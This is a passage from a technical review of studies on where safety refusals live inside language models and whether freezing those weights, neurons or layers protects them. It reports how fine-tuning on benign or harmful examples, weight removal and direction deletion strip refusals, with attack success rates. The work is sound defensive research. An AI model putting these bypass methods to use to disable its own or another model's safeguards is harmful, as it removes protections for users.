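This is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For the whole 7B model, we can calculate it from the size of the region that remains after the subtraction. If 2.41% of the weights are on the safety list only, then 2.59% are on both lists and 7.41% are on at least one, so the index is 0.35. Two random 5% lists would have an index of about 0.03.

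The overlap was lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern for directions, using the top 100 safety directions Uˢ and the top 100 utility directions Uᵘ:

similarity = ‖(Uᵘ)ᵀUˢ‖² / 100

The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.02. Lower overlap in the MLP layers makes it easier to separate a region that serves only safety. Wei and colleagues also take it as a sign that these layers hold more specialised knowledge.

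They reached a related conclusion about attention through probing, a common way to look for information inside a model. They gave the model 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions and recorded the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on these outputs to tell the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. The 7B model has 1,024 heads. For about half of them, the classifier was more than 95% accurate on instructions it hadn't been trained on, and for the worst head it was 78% accurate.

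Wei and colleagues then removed between 10 and 300 of the most accurate heads. At any given level of remaining utility, this weakened refusals less than removing the weights that SNIP and the set difference had marked. A classifier can detect harm from the output of almost any head because information about a request spreads through the whole network, but the model may not use that head's output to refuse. Removal tests are more demanding than probing because they check whether behaviour changes.

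### Do other prompts mark the same weights?

All the safety data in Wei and colleagues' paper came from one collection of prompts, AdvBench. If a model has a distinct safety region, other harmful prompts should lead to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They argue that a useful safety region needs three properties. Changing it should affect how the model handles harmful requests, it should leave other abilities alone, and different safety data should lead to the same region. Earlier papers had checked the first two to some extent, but not the third.

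Li and colleagues prepared ten sets of harmful prompts covering many kinds of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, one set came from AdvBench and nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a larger public collection. Each set contained 128 examples, as in Wei and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues used each set to mark a region in the two Llama-2 chat models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, and tried several cut-offs for the region's size. To measure how much the ten regions overlapped, they divided the number of weights that appeared in all of them by the number that appeared in at least one.

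They also tested SafeNeuron, which marks whole rows or columns of a matrix, and NLSR, which marks weights inside a LoRA adapter. These tests used slightly different groups of models. The ranges below cover all the models and cut-offs they tried.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without utility parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | individual weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | individual weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
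| SafeNeuron | row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

These figures are far higher than chance would produce, even though they look low. Two random sets, each with 1% of the weights, share 0.01% of the weights and cover 1.99% between them, so they overlap by about 0.005. For ten random sets, the expected overlap is practically zero. A ten-way comparison is also strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it is marked with all ten data sets. In the 7B model, the top 1% by SNIP score had an overlap of 0.29. As the ten regions are equally large, somewhere between 31% and 80% of each region must belong to all ten, depending on how much the rest of the regions overlap. The regions therefore share a common core, but many of the marked weights change with the data.

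But much of the core serves utility. When Li and colleagues excluded the top 2% of utility weights in the example above, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. It was 0.23 with both cut-offs at 5%, the setting with which Wei and colleagues marked 2.41% of the weights and raised ASR to 0.92. The weights that remain after excluding utility weights vary most with the choice of prompts, yet they are the ones a defender would most like to lock, because locking them would interfere least with a customer's task.

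Wanda's greater stability doesn't necessarily mean that it identifies safety weights more reliably. The sizes of the weights don't depend on the prompts, and the few very large inputs are large on almost any text, so two data sets would produce similar Wanda lists even if neither had anything to do with safety. This probably explains why excluding utility weights cut Wanda's overlap roughly in half. SNIP's gradients depend on the particular responses, so its lists can differ more.

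The source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues show this for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B by adding the data sets one at a time. Adding a ninth set from PKU-SafeRLHF last reduced the utility-free overlap by only 3.3%, so the region seemed stable, but the overlap dropped by 23.7% when the last set was instead the one from the method's original paper. A researcher who drew every sample from one collection could easily conclude that the region was stable.

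The kind of harm also affected which weights were marked. Li and colleagues built five sets, each on one subject: cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking or violence. SNIP and Wanda tended to mark more similar weights for sets with more similar meanings, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. But five sets give only ten pairs to compare, and the correlation for SNIP on the 7B model could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a freeze based on prompts about fraud and hacking might miss some of the weights that matter for refusing requests about drugs.

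A marked set can still be useful in practice. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, looked for safety neurons, meaning whole output units of the MLP. They trained a linear classifier on the units' activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and kept the units with unusually large positive weights. They found these units in ten base models and reused them to repair a fine-tuned version of each. On prompts written to get around refusals, retraining only the selected units cut the average ASR from 53.8% to 0.8%. The units are evidently a good place to retrain a model, but this doesn't show that its original refusals came from them, because units that reliably respond to harmful content may not be the ones that produce the refusal.

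*Tripwire* (2026) argues that neurons selected this way may merely correlate with the model's judgement of a request, and that the method doesn't control the share of false selections. The paper also argues that the method doesn't separate neurons specific to safety from neurons that matter for everything.

Li and colleagues measured which weights the methods marked, but not how changing those weights affected refusals, which they leave to future work. Two regions with few weights in common could both be essential for refusing. Li and colleagues also failed to reproduce a method that marks whole layers, so they give no overlap for it. They did not test ActSVD either. One untested possibility is that its ranks are more stable than individual weights, because a small change in the data may push a weight below the cut-off but only tilt a direction slightly.

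### Does safety have directions of its own?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether any subspace, meaning the space spanned by a set of directions, serves only safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the weights W₀ of the base model, the version before alignment, from the weights W_A of the aligned model. The difference W_A − W₀ is everything that alignment changed. An SVD of this difference gives its main directions, and the top k of them span the candidate safety subspace. P is the projection onto this subspace.

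These directions differ from the ones ActSVD finds, because Ponkshe and colleagues decomposed a change in the weights without using activations. They also did not subtract the directions that matter for utility.

They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and called the resulting weight change T. In the parallel test, they kept only the part of the change inside the candidate subspace, so the final weights were W_A + PT. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should hold much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the mathematics training.

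As a control, they chose the same number of directions at random from the full SVD. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. They measured utility by accuracy on school mathematics problems. The table shows results for two of the models, with a quarter of the directions kept.

| Model | Part of the change kept | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
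|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | none | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| | random quarter | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| | top quarter | 0.53 | 1.80 |
| | all | 0.61 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2 7B | none | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| | random quarter | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| | top quarter | 0.24 | 2.34 |
| | all | 0.30 | 3.41 |

In the Qwen model, the top quarter of the directions kept 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter kept about 20% of each. The top directions therefore had a larger effect than random ones, but the effect was about equally large for mathematics and harmfulness. Fine-tuning had not put more of its change in the top directions, since the share of ‖T‖² inside the subspace grew in step with the number of directions, for both top-ranked and random directions and for both useful and harmful data. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large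 effect on behaviour.

The Llama-2 figures fit this conclusion less neatly. The top quarter kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness, against 10% for a random quarter, but 40% of the mathematics gain, against 30%. The subspace seems to favour harmfulness somewhat. The accuracy figures are too coarse for a firm conclusion, since a change of 0.01 is a tenth of the whole gain, but Wei and colleagues also drew their main results from Llama-2 7B.

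Ponkshe and colleagues then tested a case closer to what a fine-tuning service might face. They trained the aligned Llama-2 7B on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics problems, which raised its mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. In the orthogonal test, they removed the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace and kept the rest, which gives the weights W_A + (I − P)T. This kind of defence would work if harmfulness fell quickly while the gain in mathematics accuracy remained.

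Harmfulness and utility fell together as Ponkshe and colleagues removed more directions. Removing the top alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. The researchers also checked that the drop in harmfulness didn't come from a general loss of ability or from the model refusing everything. In two Qwen models, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, and the refusal rate for harmless requests stayed between about 3% and 6%. When they repeated the tests one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, they found no layer where either harmfulness or utility fell without the other.

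A safety subspace might still lie outside the top directions of the alignment change. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight changes, using the same similarity measure that Wei and colleagues had applied to ActSVD's directions. Alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so a shared safety subspace should make their directions especially similar. They were more similar than chance, but never the most similar pair. In the main comparison, the most similar pair was useful and harmful fine-tuning.

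The activations gave the same picture. Harmful prompts from two collections were sometimes less similar to each other than to mathematics problems.

This is strong evidence against one simple version of the safety region, but it doesn't contradict the removal tests. Wei and colleagues had also found that the top safety direction on its own contributes to general ability. They got a usable result only after subtracting the utility directions, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not do. A small remainder specific to safety could exist inside or outside the subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues examined, and their tests might not reveal it.

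The way Ponkshe and colleagues isolated safety from the rest of alignment also has a weakness. Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so the change W_A − W₀ contains both. They therefore also trained base models on safe responses alone, but this made the models only slightly safer. Their safety-tuned Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's own chat version. Directions from such weak safety training may be a poor guide to where a properly aligned model encodes refusal. They also trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on people's preferences between responses, and it gave the same results as the main tests.

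*Safety at One Shot* examines the gradients from retraining a model to refuse, and finds that a few singular values account for most of their size. The gradient from one general refusal example points in nearly the same directions as the average over a whole batch. Restoring refusals thus needs movement in only a few directions. This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who asked whether such directions serve anything besides safety, because the few directions that restore refusals could be the same ones that training on mathematics would use.

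### A part can be necessary without being the only one

A removal test shows that the trained model depends on a part. Refusing a request takes several steps, and breaking any of them can stop the refusal. Several different regions could therefore pass the test, and each might look like the location of the model's safety. This would reconcile the removal results with the moderate overlap that Li and colleagues found. They also suggest that the region may have no sharp boundary, that it may depend on the input, or that other neurons may take over its function when it is frozen.

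In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) changed how many separate mechanisms a model had for refusing. They started from the refusal direction, which is the average of a model's activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts. Earlier research had found several directions that influence refusals, which suggests that a model has backups. But when Coalson and Hong deleted just one direction from the activations of four ordinary models, the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply in all four, so the remaining directions were not enough to maintain refusals.

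They then trained models to have working backups. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a direction the model needed for refusal, deleted it along with all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them. After this training, deleting all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised ASR from 0% to only 1%. For comparison, they trained another model with only the latest direction deleted in each round, so it could still rely on the earlier ones. Deleting all ten directions from that model raised ASR to 97%.

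Training therefore partly determines how concentrated a model's refusals are. The last five directions in the retrained Llama model were also barely active on any of the prompts. Coalson and Hong think the model may have learned to refuse in a way that no single direction captures. If so, a linear method such as ActSVD could miss it.

These distinctions matter more for a defender than for an attacker. An attacker can break refusals by damaging one part that the model needs, even if another data set would have marked a different part, but a defender has to freeze every part whose change could stop the refusals. When SNIP marks weights using one collection of prompts, it leaves out many that it would mark using another, and these stay free to change during fine-tuning.

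## What happened when the safety-critical weights were frozen?

Wei and colleagues tested the defence in one experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat. They froze the individual weights with the highest safety scores, fine-tuned the rest of the model on a few harmless examples and then gave it harmful prompts. Freezing about a tenth of the weights made no difference. Even with two thirds frozen, the model answered 89% of the prompts after training on 100 examples.

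### The experiment

Wei and colleagues trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, both without a freeze and with five different shares of its weights frozen. They measured ASR with 100 prompts and a list of refusal phrases, as in the plain removal test. The table gives the ASR for each share of frozen weights.

| Training examples | None frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
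|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The model refused nearly all of these prompts before fine-tuning, so the results with nothing frozen show how much damage fine-tuning did on its own. Freezing 9.61% of the weights changed the outcome for at most one prompt in a hundred.

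Freezing more of the weights helped when there were only 10 training examples. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.34 with 48% of the weights frozen and to 0.23 with 67%. With 50 or 100 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights had no visible effect, and freezing 67% lowered ASR by only 0.06 and 0.05, respectively.

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing counters the attack only when the attacker fine-tunes on just 10 examples and more than half of the weights are frozen. Even then, the model answered 23 of the 100 prompts. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

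The largest freeze still left about 2.2 billion weights free to change. Fine-tuning can remove refusals by training far fewer, as Lee and colleagues did with rank-16 LoRA adapters.

### How much of the model did they freeze?

The odd percentages in the table are exactly 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent multiplied by 0.961. Wei and colleagues don't explain them, but the model's dimensions suggest an answer. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32 blocks. Each contains four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices with 4,096 by 11,008 entries:

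32 × (4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008) ≈ 6.476 billion

The attention and MLP matrices hold 96.1% of the model's 6.738 billion weights. Nearly all the rest are in two large tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. Wei and colleagues probably froze 10% to 70% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices, then reported each freeze as a share of the whole model.

The round numbers also suggest that the frozen weights were the top of the safety list, including any that also matter for utility. In the removal tests, excluding the utility weights left irregular shares such as 0.86% and 2.41%, because the overlap between the safety and utility lists varies. Taking the top of a single list gives the same round share of every row.

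If so, the smallest freeze covered about four times as many weights as the 2.41% region whose removal had raised ASR to 0.92. That region came from the top 5% of each row by SNIP score. If the freeze used the same scores, it covered the top 10% of each row, including the whole region. In that case, the refusals disappeared even though every weight in the region kept its old value.

However, it is unclear whether the freeze used SNIP or Wanda, because the paper mentions only the "top-q% of safety neurons". The guide to the *alignment attribution code* of Wei, Huang and colleagues explains how to remove weights with either score and ranks with ActSVD, but it doesn't describe freezing or fine-tuning. If it was Wanda, the smallest freeze may have missed part of the region that SNIP had marked. The larger freezes would have missed less of it, but with 100 examples they did no better until they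 reached 67%.

### Weights, not directions

Wei and colleagues never froze the ranks that ActSVD finds, so their freezing result applies only to individual weights. They explain in a footnote that freezing at the rank level "cannot be easily achieved using" the utility directions Uᵘ and the safety directions Uˢ. The abstract can be misread as covering ranks too, because it says that models remain vulnerable "even when modifications to the safety-critical regions are restricted", and elsewhere the paper uses "regions" for both individual weights and ranks.

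The footnote doesn't explain the difficulty, but the two-by-two example from the description of ActSVD shows one possible problem. In that example, the top safety direction was e₂, the top utility direction was (1, 1)/√2, and the two rows of the safety-critical part ΔW were −½ and ½ times the second row of W. To keep ΔW constant during training, a defender would have to freeze the whole second row of W. This would lock all of the output along e₂, including the part that also serves utility.

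The defender could instead freeze only the direction in which ΔW points, (1, −1)/√2. Training could then still change the output along (1, 1)/√2, which accounts for half of the squared length of the safety output. A freeze therefore has to either restrict some useful training or leave part of the safety output open to change, a choice that subtracting ΔW once avoids.

The experiment therefore does not show how well ActSVD's directions would protect a model. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) later adapted both approaches into defences in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They found that protecting ranks and freezing weights reduced ASR by similar, modest amounts after training on mathematics problems.

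### Mild data, unusually strong effects

The test was easy for the defence in several ways. The training data were ordinary instructions that nobody had selected to do damage, and nobody adapted the training to get around the freeze. Wei and colleagues took the test prompts from AdvBench, the same collection they had used to find safety-relevant weights, and gave the model its usual system prompt. They reported only the plain test, not the harder ones with suffixes or resampling.

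These conditions strengthen the negative result. If freezing the weights fails when the model is fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, there is little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who can choose harmful ones.

But the training did far more damage than similar training in other studies. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples. Xia and Henderson also worked on the freezing experiment. The ASR averaged 18.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points, measured using a phrase list and all 520 AdvBench prompts. Training on the full Alpaca collection gave 43.6%. The ASR reached about 95% only after training on 100 harmful examples, or on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones.

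*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports little damage from random Alpaca data. After training on 100 random examples, the model had an average harmfulness score of 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

The ASR of 0.94 is more than six standard deviations above the average that He and colleagues found, so an unlucky choice of examples probably can't explain it. Different training settings are a more likely cause. Wei and colleagues say they followed Qi and colleagues, who used gentler settings for all of Alpaca than for small sets of harmful examples. Wei and colleagues don't say which settings they chose.

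The gentler recipe makes one pass through the data in batches of 128, so 100 examples would produce only one update. The other recipe makes five passes in batches of 10, which gives 5 updates for 10 examples and 50 for 100. This second recipe seems to fit the results better. He et al. made five passes in batches of 20, so their model received 25 updates. They had also removed examples with harmful prompts or typical refusal wording, which may explain some of the difference.

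The result is harder to apply to an ordinary customer because the fine-tuning had such a strong effect. When training pushes ASR to 0.94, slight protection from a freeze may not be visible, though the same freeze might prevent some of the damage from gentler training. The experiment is good evidence that freezing these weights doesn't protect a model from intensive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that a freeze would be useless in the milder conditions that He and colleagues tested.

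Wei and colleagues also didn't report the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues trained a newer Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, its general ability declined too. If the same happened in Wei and colleagues' experiment, some of the responses counted as successful attacks may have been nonsense. Without accuracy figures, we also can't tell whether the frozen model could still learn a customer's task, which a useful defence must allow.

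### What refusal phrases can miss

After training a model on 100 harmful examples, He and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.3% with the phrase list, but a judging model gave the worst grade for harm to only 65.8% of the responses. The table from the freezing experiment may therefore overstate how often its model gave harmful help.

This could also hide a benefit of freezing. When Lee and colleagues froze whole layers in six models and trained the other layers on harmful examples, explicit refusals almost disappeared, just as they had without a freeze. But the share of responses that Llama-Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. A phrase list would have counted all of these responses as successful attacks, although two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning.

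Wei and colleagues may have missed a similar change. Their table shows that freezing didn't preserve the wording of refusals after training on 50 or 100 examples, but it can't show whether the answers became less harmful.

### Was it the choice of weights that helped?

The improvement with 10 examples is also difficult to interpret, because Wei and colleagues didn't compare it with freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights. Any large freeze slows training, whichever weights it covers. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the training loss falls by roughly

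η · Σ m · (∂L/∂w)²

where the sum runs over all the weights and m is 0 for a frozen weight. Freezing a random 67% of the weights would remove about 67% of this sum on average, so the first update would make only a third as much progress.

With 10 examples and perhaps five updates, slower training could easily make the model lose fewer refusals. With 100 examples, there may be ten times as many updates, which gives the training time to catch up. This would produce the pattern in the table even if the frozen weights had no special role in refusals. The pattern would also fit if the frozen weights do matter for refusals but longer training gets around them. Freezing randomly chosen weights instead would help separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for layers by freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

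The lack of a comparison with randomly frozen weights matters much less for the negative result. Freezing the top-scoring 10% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices gave no visible protection at any number of examples, so there was no benefit to compare.

Some of the smaller differences, such as the drop in ASR from 0.53 to 0.40, may be partly due to chance. With 100 prompts, an ASR near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05 from the choice of prompts alone, and separate training runs can differ by more than that, as He and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues ran another experiment three times but don't report repeats for this one. The fall to 0.23 is harder to attribute to chance, since ASR went down with each larger freeze.

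The experiment also covered only one model. Wei and colleagues didn't freeze the weights of Llama-2-13b-Chat, which had kept more of its refusals in most of the rank-removal tests.

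## Do later freezing methods withstand harmful training data?

Later methods freeze whole neurons or layers instead of individual weights. Their results look much better than those of Wei and colleagues, but most of the good results come from training on harmless data. When Lee and colleagues trained six models on 100 harmful examples each, freezing at least half the layers preserved almost no refusals. The same freeze worked well on some models when only a few examples were harmful.

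### Freezing whole neurons

Li and Kim (2024) offer the most optimistic view of freezing in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They propose that safety alignment teaches a model a fairly simple binary classification task, choosing whether to fulfill or refuse a request, and that the model also needs some standard refusals to fall back on. If that is all alignment adds, a small part of the network should be enough to hold it.

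To find that part, Li and Kim removed whole neurons, rather than individual weights, from aligned models and checked which abilities suffered. They sorted the neurons into four groups: those that matter only for safety, only for utility, for both, or for neither. Wei and colleagues' set difference marks only the safety-only group.

Li and Kim froze about 7.5% of a model during fine-tuning and report that it kept its refusals and still learned new tasks. They also found that about 20% of the units in a pre-trained model were redundant. Using these units for safety alignment reduced the loss of general ability that such training often causes.

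All their freezing tests used harmless data from Alpaca, Dolly or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The results were weaker on Llama-3 and Mistral models.

Wei and colleagues had frozen 9.61% of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a larger share, with no visible benefit. The two results don't necessarily conflict. One percentage counts whole neurons and the other counts scattered weights, so they aren't equivalent. Wei and colleagues' training was also unusually destructive.

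### Freezing a band of layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, freeze entire layers. To find where a model begins to treat malicious and normal questions differently, they studied how the vectors for each change from layer to layer. They identified a continuous band of middle layers, which they call safety layers.

They set the edges of the band by scaling the weights of different groups of layers and watching for changes in over-rejection, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The version published at ICLR in 2025, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, also aims to find a small group of layers crucial for recognising malicious questions.

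Their defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients in the safety layers to zero and trains all the other layers. The published safety layers, counting from 0, are 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini and 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it. The first three models have 32 layers and the last has 18, so SPPFT freezes between 16% and 33% of the layers.

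According to Lee and colleagues, the published result is that freezing largely preserves refusals, whereas full fine-tuning destroys them. They also note that the evaluation used either ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which teach a model to respond in a particular way when a trigger appears. Li, Yao and colleagues describe their backdoor data as non-malicious. The result therefore supports freezing when the data aren't openly harmful, and a company could apply freezing without examining each customer's examples.

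Li, Su and colleagues failed to reproduce this layer method when they compared safety regions in 2026. A failed reproduction can have many causes, including small differences in implementation, so it doesn't prove that the layers are unimportant. But it makes their exact boundaries less certain, and a defender has to find those boundaries before using SPPFT on a new model.

### SN-Tune trains the safety neurons

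*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two related methods, SN-Tune and RSN-Tune, to retrain the neurons that matter for safety while holding all other neurons fixed. The methods are easy to mistake for freezing defences, which hold the safety-critical parts fixed instead.

For Zhao and colleagues, a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix. They measure its importance for a harmful request x by setting it to zero and seeing how much the layer's output h(x) changes:

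importance = ‖h without the neuron(x) − h(x)‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if this change exceeds a fixed threshold for every harmful request in a collection. In Llama2-7B-Chat, deactivating safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, raised the average ASR on three sets of harmful prompts from 4.2% to 87.2%. Deactivating the same number of random neurons raised it to only 6.0%. Deactivating the safety neurons also lowered the average score on two tests of general ability from 36.5 to 34.8, slightly below the 35.6 with random neurons deactivated.

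SN-Tune (safety neuron tuning) trains only these safety neurons and freezes the rest of the model, which is more than 99% of it. The training data is 50 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. SN-Tune reduced the average attack success rate across plain requests and three kinds of adversarial attack from 65.5% to 2.0% on Llama3-8B-Instruction and from 70.8% to 4.5% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each run took about two minutes and didn't reduce general ability.

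Customers of a fine-tuning service may train the model on other data after SN-Tune has been applied. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Training on GSM8K raised Llama2-7B-Chat's ASR on plain requests from 0% to 41% without any extra safety training, and to 38% with SN-Tune beforehand. On Mistral, SN-Tune reduced the ASR on plain requests from 36% to 0%, but training on GSM8K then raised it to 72%, not much better than the 79% without SN-Tune.

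Zhao and colleagues suspected that mathematics training was changing the safety neurons because the model also uses many of them for general tasks. They ran the same detection method on Wikipedia text to find these general "foundation neurons". RSN-Tune (robust safety neuron tuning) leaves them out and trains only the remaining safety neurons on refusals. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the ASR was 26% on Llama2-7B-Chat and 41% on Mistral. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was about the same as without RSN-Tune.

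RSN-Tune's benefit comes from which neurons receive safety training before the customer's data arrive. Zhao and colleagues do not describe freezing any neurons during the GSM8K training, although Li and Kim say they did. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore can't show how well freezing safety neurons would work, even when the training data are harmless. Kim and colleagues later used SN-Tune's neuron scores as a baseline for their own defence.

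RSN-Tune also leaves considerable damage, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to having too few safety neurons that don't overlap with foundation neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which identifies safety neurons with a different method, also reports a high overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons. Freezing the shared neurons may make the customer's task harder to learn, but leaving them trainable may not protect the model's refusals.

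The methods also differ in where they locate safety. In Llama2-7B-Chat, Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons in attention matrices, and deactivating those in the first ten layers almost completely removed refusals. SPPFT freezes layers 6 to 14 of the same model and leaves the first six trainable. Wei and colleagues had found that safety and utility were easier to separate in the MLP matrices than in attention.

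The set of neurons identified as safety-critical also depends on the language of the prompts used to find them. Zhao and colleagues identified safety neurons separately with English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese prompts, and the overlap between languages was typically below 30%. If a company used only English prompts to choose which neurons to freeze, most of the safety neurons found with other languages could remain trainable.

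### A direct test with harmful examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals as a side effect, whereas harmful examples directly train the model to answer harmful requests. With frozen weights F and trainable weights T, training adjusts T to reduce the loss L(F, T).

When the training examples are harmful, the loss is small only if the model assigns high probability to harmful responses, so every update pushes the trainable weights towards producing them. Freezing the other weights can prevent this only if training cannot reach any values of the trainable weights that produce those responses.

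Lee and colleagues tested this on all six of their models. They trained each model for three passes over pairs of harmful requests and responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, using rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. To decide which layers to freeze, they first attacked each model without a freeze and looked for the depth at which they could restore its refusals.

They did this by running the original model and the attacked model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced all of the attacked model's activations with the original model's, for the prompt and for each new token. The attacked model's remaining layers then processed these activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing activations at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, but replacing them at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%.

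The transition depth is the shallowest layer tested at which this replacement restores at least half as many refusals as it does at the last layer. There is a strong argument for freezing everything up to that depth, because the attacked model's upper layers can still refuse if they receive the original activations. Protecting the layers that produce those activations therefore seems likely to protect the refusals.

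Lee and colleagues then repeated the attack with only the layers up to roughly this depth frozen. They also tried freezing the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network. This comparison shows whether any benefit comes from which layers are frozen or from training fewer weights.

The table shows the results for 100 harmful examples. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase and was fluent. Llama-Guard classified responses as safe or unsafe. Each range covers three training runs.

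| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze | Unsafe, same number frozen at other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | first 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | first 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
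| OLMo-2-7B | first 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | first 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | first 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

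Explicit refusals disappeared on all six models. On Yi-1.5-9B, this happened even though training could change only the last eight of 48 layers.

The attack needed no special technique to get around the freeze. Lee and colleagues call it adaptive because the attacker knows which layers are frozen and trains the rest, but a fine-tuning service's training program would automatically train those same layers for any customer.

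Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and refusals again fell to between 0.00 and 0.01 despite the freeze, so LoRA wasn't the reason for the failure either. With the first 18 layers frozen, the remaining weights could fit the harmful responses about as well as the whole model could. The final training loss was 0.14 to 0.16 with the freeze and 0.13 to 0.17 without it.

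### SPPFT's own layers

SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers rather than freezing from the first layer upwards, so Lee and colleagues also tested the published SPPFT bands on the four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had reported them. They used full fine-tuning, as SPPFT does, but trained on the same 100 harmful examples as before. For comparison, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network.

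| Model | SPPFT layers | Refusals before attack | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, SPPFT freeze | Refusals, equal band higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

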